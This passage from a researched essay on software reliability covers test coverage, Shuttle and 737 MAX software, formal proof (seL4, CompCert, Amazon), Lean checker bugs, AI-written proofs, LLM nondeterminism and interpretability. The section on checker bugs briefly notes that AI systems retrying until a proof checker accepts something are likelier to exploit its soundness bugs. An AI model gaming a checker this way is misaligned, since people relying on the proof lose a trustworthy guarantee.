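`if (on_ground && (left_turning || right_turning))`

Four tests are enough:

| Test | On the ground | Left wheel turning | Right wheel turning | Raise spoilers |
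|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of the left wheel in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of the right. Trying every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten conditions, the rule needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

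Level B requires only that the tests produce both outcomes of each decision. Tests 1 and 2 would meet that requirement, but they would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the right wheel.

But all four tests would pass if the programmer had written "exactly one wheel" where the requirement says "at least one". The spoilers would then stay down in a normal landing, when both wheels turn. The coverage rule does not require a test of that case, but developers would almost certainly catch the error, because DO-178C also makes them write tests from the requirements and a normal landing is an obvious case.

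Tests of the Shuttle program also missed an error introduced in 1983, when a programmer left out the statements that should have grouped some instructions together. If an astronaut typed an invalid number, the computer displayed a warning but processed the number anyway, overwriting unrelated data. According to Orr, the tests covered both outcomes of every decision, so they ran the faulty code, but they recorded only what happened inside that part of the program, and the damage was elsewhere.

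### Why ordinary software works as well as it does

Most software gets nothing like this treatment, yet much of it is still reliable enough to be useful. This puzzled Tony Hoare, who had done much of the early work on proving programs correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996), he admits that most of the disasters researchers had predicted twenty years earlier had not happened. One study had linked several thousand deaths to computers, but software errors explained only about ten of them.

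Part of Hoare's answer is that good teams use tests to judge their methods. A factory that finds a faulty product looks for the cause in the production line, much as the Shuttle group did. If a program passes severe tests the first time, that is evidence that its programmers work carefully, and so that the untested parts are sound too.

Fixing bugs as they are found also works better than one might expect. Hoare compares it to swatting mosquitoes without draining the swamp. This fails against real mosquitoes, but it would work if there were two kinds, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. People would soon kill the first kind and could live with the second. Most customers use a program in much the same ways every day, so they quickly run into the defects that matter to them.

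Hoare supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, and each error would occur only about once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 500,000 such errors, and fixing 100 a year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them. He thinks supplier and customer may do better to leave them alone, which agrees with what Adams found at IBM. The division of bugs into two kinds is Hoare's conjecture, and it assumes that nobody is looking for the gentle ones, as attackers do.

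Programmers also build in extra protection, as civil engineers do when they make a beam several times stronger than necessary. They check for conditions that should be impossible, set time limits on replies, and restart systems automatically. In one type of system, programs that searched for implausible records and reset them raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare notes that these resets occasionally lost data, and that nobody noticed the loss in a telephone exchange but it would be unacceptable in air traffic control.

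Theory helped indirectly. Hoare gives much of the credit to type checking, in which the compiler confirms that each variable holds only the kind of value the programmer declared. Logicians worked out many of the ideas behind type checking, and programmers now benefit without proving anything themselves. Rust's ownership rules take this approach further.

### Does the process cause the reliability?

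Fishman reports that the Shuttle group cut its error rate by 90% in ten years while improving its process. But Orr says that the group's capacity for testing also grew greatly after the Shuttle fleet moved to new computers in 1991. NASA also tested each version for six to nine months after delivery, and the group had plenty of money, experienced staff and a single customer.

The program also changed slowly. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) found in *Defect evolution in a product line environment* that each release altered or added only about 6% of the core code, so most of the program had already been through years of testing. Fishman's comparison of the 17 errors in 11 versions with 5,000 in a commercial program of similar complexity is therefore misleading.

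A fairer comparison uses only the lines that changed. Zelkowitz and Rus give an average of about 45,000 changed lines per release, including code for specific missions. If Fishman's 11 versions were similar, they had 17 errors in about 495,000 changed lines, or 0.03 per thousand. Hoare's crude estimate for professionally written programs is one to ten errors per thousand lines. The Shuttle group's rate is about 30 times lower than even the low end of that range, although there had been little time to find errors in its newest versions.

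It's hard to separate the effects of the process from those of the people. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a NASA presentation, reports that morale and staff turnover were at their worst between 1993 and 1998. Fishman's low error counts come from the middle of that period, which suggests that the process could keep errors low even then. The antenna defect is better evidence that the process itself helped, because the group found it by following the fourth step. But nobody has given the same process to an ordinary team with an ordinary budget and compared the results.

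### Arguing that a program has no defects

Even a process that clearly works leaves assessors with the problem of what to conclude about one particular program. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, point out that engineers who add another round of checks usually hope to make the program free of dangerous defects. They don't think of it as lowering a failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini show how to put both ideas into one formula. If *P*₀ is the probability that a program has no defects, and a defective one fails on a fraction θ of its uses, the chance that it gets through *T* uses without failing is:

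*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) × (1 − θ)^*T*

Only the second part shrinks as *T* grows. One of their examples is a type of airliner with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years. That is 3.6 million flights in all:

| What engineers can show about the software | Chance of no failure in 3.6 million flights |
|---|---|
| It fails on one flight in a million | 3% |
| It fails on one flight in ten million | 70% |
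| It is 90% likely to have no defects | At least 90% |

To justify the 90%, assessors would need a record of similar programs developed with the same process. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 such programs would be enough if all were free of defects. Bertolino and Strigini say nobody was collecting these statistics.

The Shuttle group's record does not support the claim, because Fishman reports one error in each of its last three versions. A narrower claim is more plausible, since Orr says that after flights resumed in 1988, nobody found any more potentially fatal defects in software that had already flown. Bertolino and Strigini would also consider the claim for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit, or when a proof rules out a particular type of failure.

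They criticise aviation authorities for not closing this gap. DO-178B, the version of the standard then in force, did not require an estimate of how likely the software was to fail. They accept that certification may lead developers to do better work but say it is "not a sound decision-making process". They also recommend realistic testing even when it cannot show that a program is good enough, because it can show that one is terrible, as it would have for Ariane 5.

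### When the requirements are wrong

Bertolino and Strigini count a program as free of defects only if it does what its users need as well as what its specification says. The Shuttle group's methods were weaker at checking users' needs. The National Research Council found that inspections mostly compared one description of the software with a more detailed one, and generally did not check whether the requirements were right.

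This nearly ruined a mission in May 1992, when the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded satellite. The routine that calculated its engine firings failed to converge on an answer because it combined high-precision numbers with limits stored at lower precision. The requirements had specified those precisions, so the software had passed every test. The crew reached the satellite using a value sent from the ground. A contractor had earlier built a tool that listed more than 3,400 places where the program mixed precisions, but to save money NASA had followed up in detail only on functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include this routine.

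The Boeing 737 MAX is a much worse case. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to make it handle more like the older models. In both crashes, events followed the same pattern:

1. A faulty sensor reported that the nose was much too high relative to the airflow.
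2. MCAS, which used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.
3. The pilots used switches on their controls to bring the nose back up.
4. A few seconds later the sensor reading was still high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators traced the crashes to the design and the assumptions behind it, not to a coding mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail, so it rated a false activation as less than catastrophic and accepted the reliance on one sensor. The faulty sensor reading that caused the false activation also set off several cockpit warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise.

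Stricter testing of the code would not have revealed this. In simplified form, MCAS acted if the sensor reading was too high, the flaps were up, and the autopilot was off. Four tests of that decision would satisfy DO-178C's strictest coverage rule, and the code would pass all four whether or not the sensor reading was correct. DO-178C starts from the aircraft's requirements, and engineers use a separate process to assess whether those requirements are safe.

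Boeing fixed MCAS by changing what the software was required to do. It now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and it can't push the nose down further than pilots can correct by pulling back on the control column. US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

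## Machine-checked proof and its gaps

Rust's compiler and Astrée can rule out certain errors on every possible input. Formal verification extends this to any property people can specify. It produces a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof.

Besides the specification, such a proof needs a model of the machine, which describes what each instruction does. Somebody then uses a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) to write a step-by-step proof that the program meets the specification on that machine. A fairly small part of the proof assistant, the checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. People who rely on the proof have to trust the specification, the model and the checker, but they don't have to read the proof or trust its author.

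### Proving a loop correct

This program divides one whole number, `x`, by another, `y`, using repeated subtraction. It leaves the quotient in `q` and the remainder in `r`. Hoare used the same example in his 1969 paper.

```
q = 0;
r = x;
while (r >= y) {
    r = r - y;
    q = q + 1;
}
```

The specification has two parts. At the start, `x` must be at least 0 and `y` at least 1. At the end, *x* = *q* × *y* + *r* must hold, and *r* must be at least 0 and less than *y*. Dividing 17 by 5 goes like this:

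| Passes completed | `q` | `r` | *q* × 5 + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The last column never changes. A statement that stays true on every pass of a loop is called an invariant, and here it is that *x* = *q* × *y* + *r* and *r* is at least 0. The proof uses it as follows:

1. Before the first pass, *q* is 0 and *r* is *x*, so the invariant is true.
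2. Each pass subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. The new total is (*q* + 1) × *y* + (*r* − *y*), which equals the old one. *r* can't become negative, because a pass happens only if *r* is at least *y*.
3. The loop stops only when *r* is less than *y*. Together with the invariant, that is exactly what the specification requires.
4. The loop does stop, because each pass reduces *r* by at least 1.

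These four steps cover every permitted input, about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs with Java's 32-bit numbers, whereas testers could try only a small fraction of them.

The fourth step depends on *y* being at least 1. If *y* is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and runs forever, yet the first three steps are still valid. Those steps show only that any answer the program gives will be right, which computer scientists call a safety property. A guarantee that the program eventually answers is a liveness property, and it needs its own proof.

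A proof also depends on its model of the machine. No number in this loop ever exceeds `x`, so 32-bit arithmetic is safe. But if a proof of the binary search program assumed that integers have no size limit, the proof would succeed and the program would still crash on very long lists.

### Two proved programs and a metro line

One of the best-known proofs about a program concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof, finished in 2009, was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools.

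Slides from NICTA (2009), the institute where the group worked, list the bugs the group found. Testing exposed 16, while work on the proof exposed 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The proof also took far more effort than testing (about 12 person-years for the kernel alone), so these counts don't show that it found bugs more efficiently. Work on the proof exposed mistakes in the specification because a proof compares two descriptions of the same system, and either can be wrong.

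*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later proofs that cover the compiled seL4 kernel and its control over what each program may access. These proofs let people predict how seL4 will respond to an untried request, as long as the hardware behaves as modelled. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls seL4 "one of the safest OS kernels", though this is a general judgement and not a count of failures.

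CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. Its lead developer, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that it had taken about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If a program gives different answers when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong, so the testers didn't need to know the right answer. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

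Yang's team found several of the CompCert bugs in its front end, the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. Two others came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a 16-bit number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, which the next tool in the chain rejected. In about six processor-years of testing, Csmith found no case where the latest development version of CompCert produced a program that gave wrong answers. Every other compiler in the study had produced such programs.

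Line 14 of the Paris Metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Engineers at Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software using the B method, in which developers start with an abstract specification and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version satisfies the previous one. The method produced about 86,000 lines of Ada code. The engineers, reporting on their own work, said they found no bugs in it during later testing or in its first years of service.

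### Checking designs at Amazon

Proving all the code in a large online service correct would be a huge job, so Amazon's engineers mostly check designs. They have done this since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They describe a design in a mathematical language called TLA+ and run a model checker on it. Curiosity's engineers also used a model checker on parts of the rover's software.

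*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) explains that Amazon adopted P, a language closer to ordinary programming, because many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn. The S3 storage team used P when it changed the service so that users would always see the latest version of their data, and it found several design bugs early. Checking designs can also make a service faster, because engineers can test whether a risky shortcut breaks anything. In the Aurora database, engineers found a way to save a transaction in one and a half network round trips instead of two.

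A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. Antithesis makes this point about Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Raft has a formal specification, but it covers only the core of the method, and programmers still introduce bugs when they turn it into a working product. Amazon has several ways to narrow this gap:

- PObserve, a tool from 2023, compares the logs of a running system with its P model.
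- Engineers proved security properties of one version of Cedar, a language for access rules. They then test the faster version that customers use by checking that it gives the same answers.
- For Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines, they proved key properties of the Rust code itself.

A model covers only what somebody puts in it. Amazon uses P to model DynamoDB, but the October 2025 outage began with a race condition in the programs that managed the database's network addresses. A model of the database alone could not have revealed it. Brooker and Desai write that metastable failures, such as retry loops, don't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and liveness, so Amazon studies them with simulations. They give no figures for how many failures this work has prevented.

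### Sixteen defects in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months of reading and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
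| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the same request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If part of the proof software crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |

None of the bugs found in the verified systems was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, which are notoriously difficult to get right. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems were much larger and far more widely used, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked on the part they covered.

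One of the Verdi bugs shows how unverified code can undermine a proof. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't check whether a user's text contained any, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. The verified part correctly processed both commands, and the server sent two replies where the user's program expected one. Later requests then received the wrong answers.

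In another case, code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified function crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The code ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not model.

IronFleet's program filtered out repeated requests, though its specification didn't require it to. To show this, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. Breaking a program on purpose is a good way to test a specification, because if the proof still succeeds, the specification is missing something.

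A verified part can fail in a way its specification forbids only if the programmers make a mistake and the model or tools fail to catch it, whereas in unverified code the programmers' mistake is enough. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its interfaces with the outside.

### Verified programs under attack in 2026

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer used Claude in April 2026 to attack a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In 105 million runs, a fuzzer found no memory errors in the library's own code (main figures quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). It found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One let an attacker disrupt the program in a way that no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, unverified C++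 code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

Customers can't always tell how much of a product the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises libcrux, an encryption library that its makers advertise as formally verified. Symbolic Software submitted four corrections in two days and later reported a fifth problem, which attackers could use to disrupt decryption. This is one critic's account, but it is a good reason to ask which parts of a "verified" product have proofs and what those proofs show.

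### When the checker is wrong

A few defects in 2026 were in the checker itself. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it and listed no extra assumptions. It passed only because the checker skipped a necessary check in one unusual situation. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a false statement and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour, according to extracts in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

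The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, took this as evidence that a second checker had not been enough protection. According to the postmortem, though, the proof passed only an old version of nanoda, with an unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week earlier. Release notes from Lean (2026) therefore advise people who check untrusted proofs to update both programs. The worry with N-version programming was that two teams would make the same mistake, but here one carefully constructed proof exploited two different mistakes.

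In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another way to fool Lean. The logical definition and compiled code of one text-handling function gave different answers. Proofs can opt to rely on compiled code, and those that did could use the disagreement to "prove" anything. Lean's list of assumptions did show that such a proof relied on the compiler, so a careful reader would have been suspicious.

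People writing honest proofs are unlikely to run into such bugs, but AI systems that keep trying until the checker accepts something are more likely to hit one. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that this "is going to keep happening."

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reported considerable disagreement about whether proof was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI has since made proofs much easier to write. In 2026 dozens of copies of Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. Anthropic gives its length as 13 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, the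 building blocks of finite symmetry. AI agents directed by humans wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

In both cases, mathematicians had already published a proof for the AI to follow and agreed on what the theorem says. Anthropic could confirm that Claude had proved the right statement by comparing it with the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. Programmers rarely have an agreed statement of what their software should do.

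AI has made similar progress on proofs about programs. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, asked Claude to prove one step of a compiler correct, using experts' proof of a related step as a template. Claude took about 96 hours, compared with several months for the experts, and Paraskevopoulou wrote none of the proof by hand. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general coding agent proved every theorem the researchers set it from an expert library, with up to thirty attempts at each. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI to prove that encryption code written for real products met specifications taken from existing libraries.

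The most ambitious example is xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it with Claude's help in 102 days, including the time to build their tools.

| Proof | What it covers | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | About 25 person-years for the whole project |
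| Compiler step, by experts | One transformation | 5,300 | Several months |
| Related compiler step, by AI | One transformation | 7,800 | About 96 hours |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code | 1.6 million | 102 days |

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full time, 102 days comes to less than seven person-months. The two kernel proofs differ in scope, since the xv6 proof goes down to individual steps within the processor's instructions and includes several ordinary programs, but it still took far less human effort.

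The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, as well as one in the official model of the processor and another in a tool for translating that model. The bugs in xv6 had survived even though it is tiny for an operating system and was written to be read.

### Someone still has to say what is right

Kaashoek and Zeldovich say they have not proved xv6 "correct or bug-free". Their main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem holds for every possible timing of the processor's eight cores and also covers power failures.

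But a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem is a safety property, like the first three steps of the division proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does print the words. They also have not proved that one program can't obtain another's private data. Someone would have to decide that this property matters and prove another theorem for it.

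AI can help draft specifications, but people have to judge whether those specifications describe what they want. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and were heavily involved in writing the specifications that connect its parts. Their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. A perfect proof that MCAS met its original requirements would not have made it safe, because those requirements were wrong.

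Proof has usually also required a system designed for it. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991) argued that engineers must plan from the start how they will verify a system. One of their examples is a five-processor system that must keep working if any one processor fails. To show this by testing, engineers would have to cause more than a million faults, which would take nearly two years at one a minute. They don't need that experiment if they design the system so that they can prove a single failure is harmless. The seL4 team likewise chose a design that made proof manageable, and Amazon designed Cedar with proof in mind.

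Johnson and Butler also thought that the reasoning needed for such proofs was "far beyond" the AI research of their day. Progress in AI has made that judgement out of date, and it may be weakening their argument about design too. Nobody designed xv6 to be verified, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it apart from fixing the bugs. However, xv6 is a short, clearly written teaching system, and the Linux kernel is several thousand times as long.

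## What inspection and exact reruns reveal about neural networks

A programmer writes each line of a program for a reason, even if the reason is mistaken. Training, by contrast, sets a neural network's weights automatically, through a huge number of small adjustments that improve the network's outputs on examples.

### Weights, activations and interventions

A network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers that come out are activations. A very small network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, might compute:

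- *h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
- output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Every weight in this network is 1 or −1. Someone who reads them can work out that the output is the absolute difference between the two inputs. That holds for every pair of numbers, so in this case reading the weights is enough to predict the output for an untried input.

Researchers can also intervene. They run the network on an input, replace one activation with another value, and let the rest of the calculation continue from there:

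| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Output with *h*₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first row shows that the output depends on *h*₁, which a recording could only suggest. In the second row, the same intervention does not change the output, so a researcher who tried only inputs like the one in that row might conclude that *h*₁ was useless.

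### Olah's comparisons with brains and compiled programs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that for decades most people assumed neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes". He credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to look inside them. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers have all of a network's connections and weights, and can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise. Neuroscientists can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and even a complete map of a brain's connections would not give their strengths.

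Researchers can also make precise changes to a network. Olah mentions one team that removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off particular neurons, and another that stopped a game-playing program from detecting one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers everywhere can study the same network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons. Olah and colleagues, for example, all knew that neuron 447 in one layer of an image network called InceptionV1 detected cars.

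Olah also compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering, in which people work out what a compiled program does without its source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the weights correspond to the compiled program, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. Olah hopes that weights, like code, can give a manageably short description of a system's answers to every possible input, and expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

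Reverse engineers usually have no variable names, so they have to work out what each piece of memory represents. Programmers and hardware make this easier by keeping most data in separate units. Some neurons, like the car detector, also represent one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons in part of a language model can give equally sparse descriptions. This may let researchers skip the autoencoder, although a person may not be able to understand even a short list of active neurons.

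A compiled program differs from a neural network in that it was translated from source code. A person divided that code into functions, chose the variables, and meant each part to do something, so reverse engineers can look for familiar designs and expect to find them. A network's weights have no original source to recover, and the calculation may not divide into parts that a person would think of naming. There is also no intended calculation to compare it with. People could recognize the midpoint line in binary search as wrong because they knew what a midpoint was, but they can't check a single weight this way because it has no correct value.

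### Why one prompt can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

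Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 1, 4 and 4:

- **One after another.** 1,230 + 1 is 1,231, which rounds to 1,230. Each 4 then disappears in the same way, and the total is 1,230.
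- **In two halves.** The first half comes to 1,230 and the second to 8. Together they make 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between them. The order of the additions then depends on how many other people are using the service, which makes their requests a hidden input, like the thread schedule in the SQLite race.

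Thinking Machines Lab points out that the usual calculations in a language model don't depend on which parallel core finishes first, although many engineers had blamed the variation in results on that unpredictable order. If the server receives exactly the same batch again, it gives identical results.

To measure the effect, the company gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead models that reason at length to different chains of reasoning and affect their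 accuracy.

### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Others soon adopted the method and made it faster. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. It recommended the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option, still in beta, in vLLM, a rival program.

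In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that a single request needing determinism could slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that such slowdowns had kept the feature out of ordinary services. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used batch-invariant routines in both training and running a major model, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the time per token with determinism to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal on two models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. Determinism matters for testing because, as *Detent* also showed, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems under SGLang's standard settings.

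An exact rerun also needs matching hardware and software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the processor model, software, number format and division of work between processors all stayed the same.

Exact repeatability helps engineers debug and stabilize training. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that repeatable training makes it easier to find the cause of a sudden jump in errors. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers while another adjusts the weights, and training can collapse if the two round numbers differently. Thinking Machines Lab kept training stable by making the two programs' calculations match exactly, as did Xin and colleagues.

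But getting the same biography of Feynman a thousand times shows only how the model answers that one prompt. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could run.

### A microprocessor that neuroscience could not explain

Jonas and Kording (2017) also had repeatable runs and complete recordings for *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped its wiring so accurately that a simulation could run old video games. Jonas and Kording could record or alter any of its 3,510 transistors, and they could check their conclusions because engineers know exactly how the chip works.

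In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502 chip starting three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add two digits, so it would be wrong to call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might.

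Other methods gave equally tempting results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest point on the screen | A few transistors followed the brightness closely | The examples examined had no direct role in setting it |
| Check whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | Correct, but the accumulator also influences the registers, and the analysis missed this for *Pitfall* |
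| Reduce all the activity to six underlying patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Correct, but this says little about how the chip processes information |

Access was still valuable, because nobody could have built the simulation without the complete wiring diagram. But analyzing the recordings didn't reveal the adders, registers and instructions that electrical engineering students learn about.

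Jonas and Kording write of the chip that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking," but they don't conclude that the task was impossible. They think experimenters would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had had a theoretical reason to look for adders. Methods designed to find parts within parts might also have helped. Their experiment was also narrow, covering only the start of three games. They recommend that scientists test their methods on systems whose workings are already known, and researchers have since begun to do this with neural networks.

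### How much can researchers explain?

One of the most ambitious methods is circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* demonstrates it on an 18-layer language model. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a substitute for part of each layer. It imitates the original's outputs but calculates them from features that are easier to interpret.
2. They run a prompt through the model with the substitute in place and record which features are active.
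3. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and draw the result as a graph.
4. They test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

The graph describes a single prompt, and the substitute may not calculate the answer the way the original does. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. A person needs a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

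Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a mechanism researchers already understood, in line with the kind of advice Jonas and Kording gave. The results largely supported the method, though there were hints that the substitute model may break a calculation into different pieces than the original model does.

Interventions have also confirmed that some features have the effects their labels describe. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its language models, contains representations of emotion concepts that causally influence its outputs, according to the abstract in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.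 This finding helps predict the effect of an intervention from the network's internals, but not the model's answer to an untried prompt.

### Do explanations help predict new answers?

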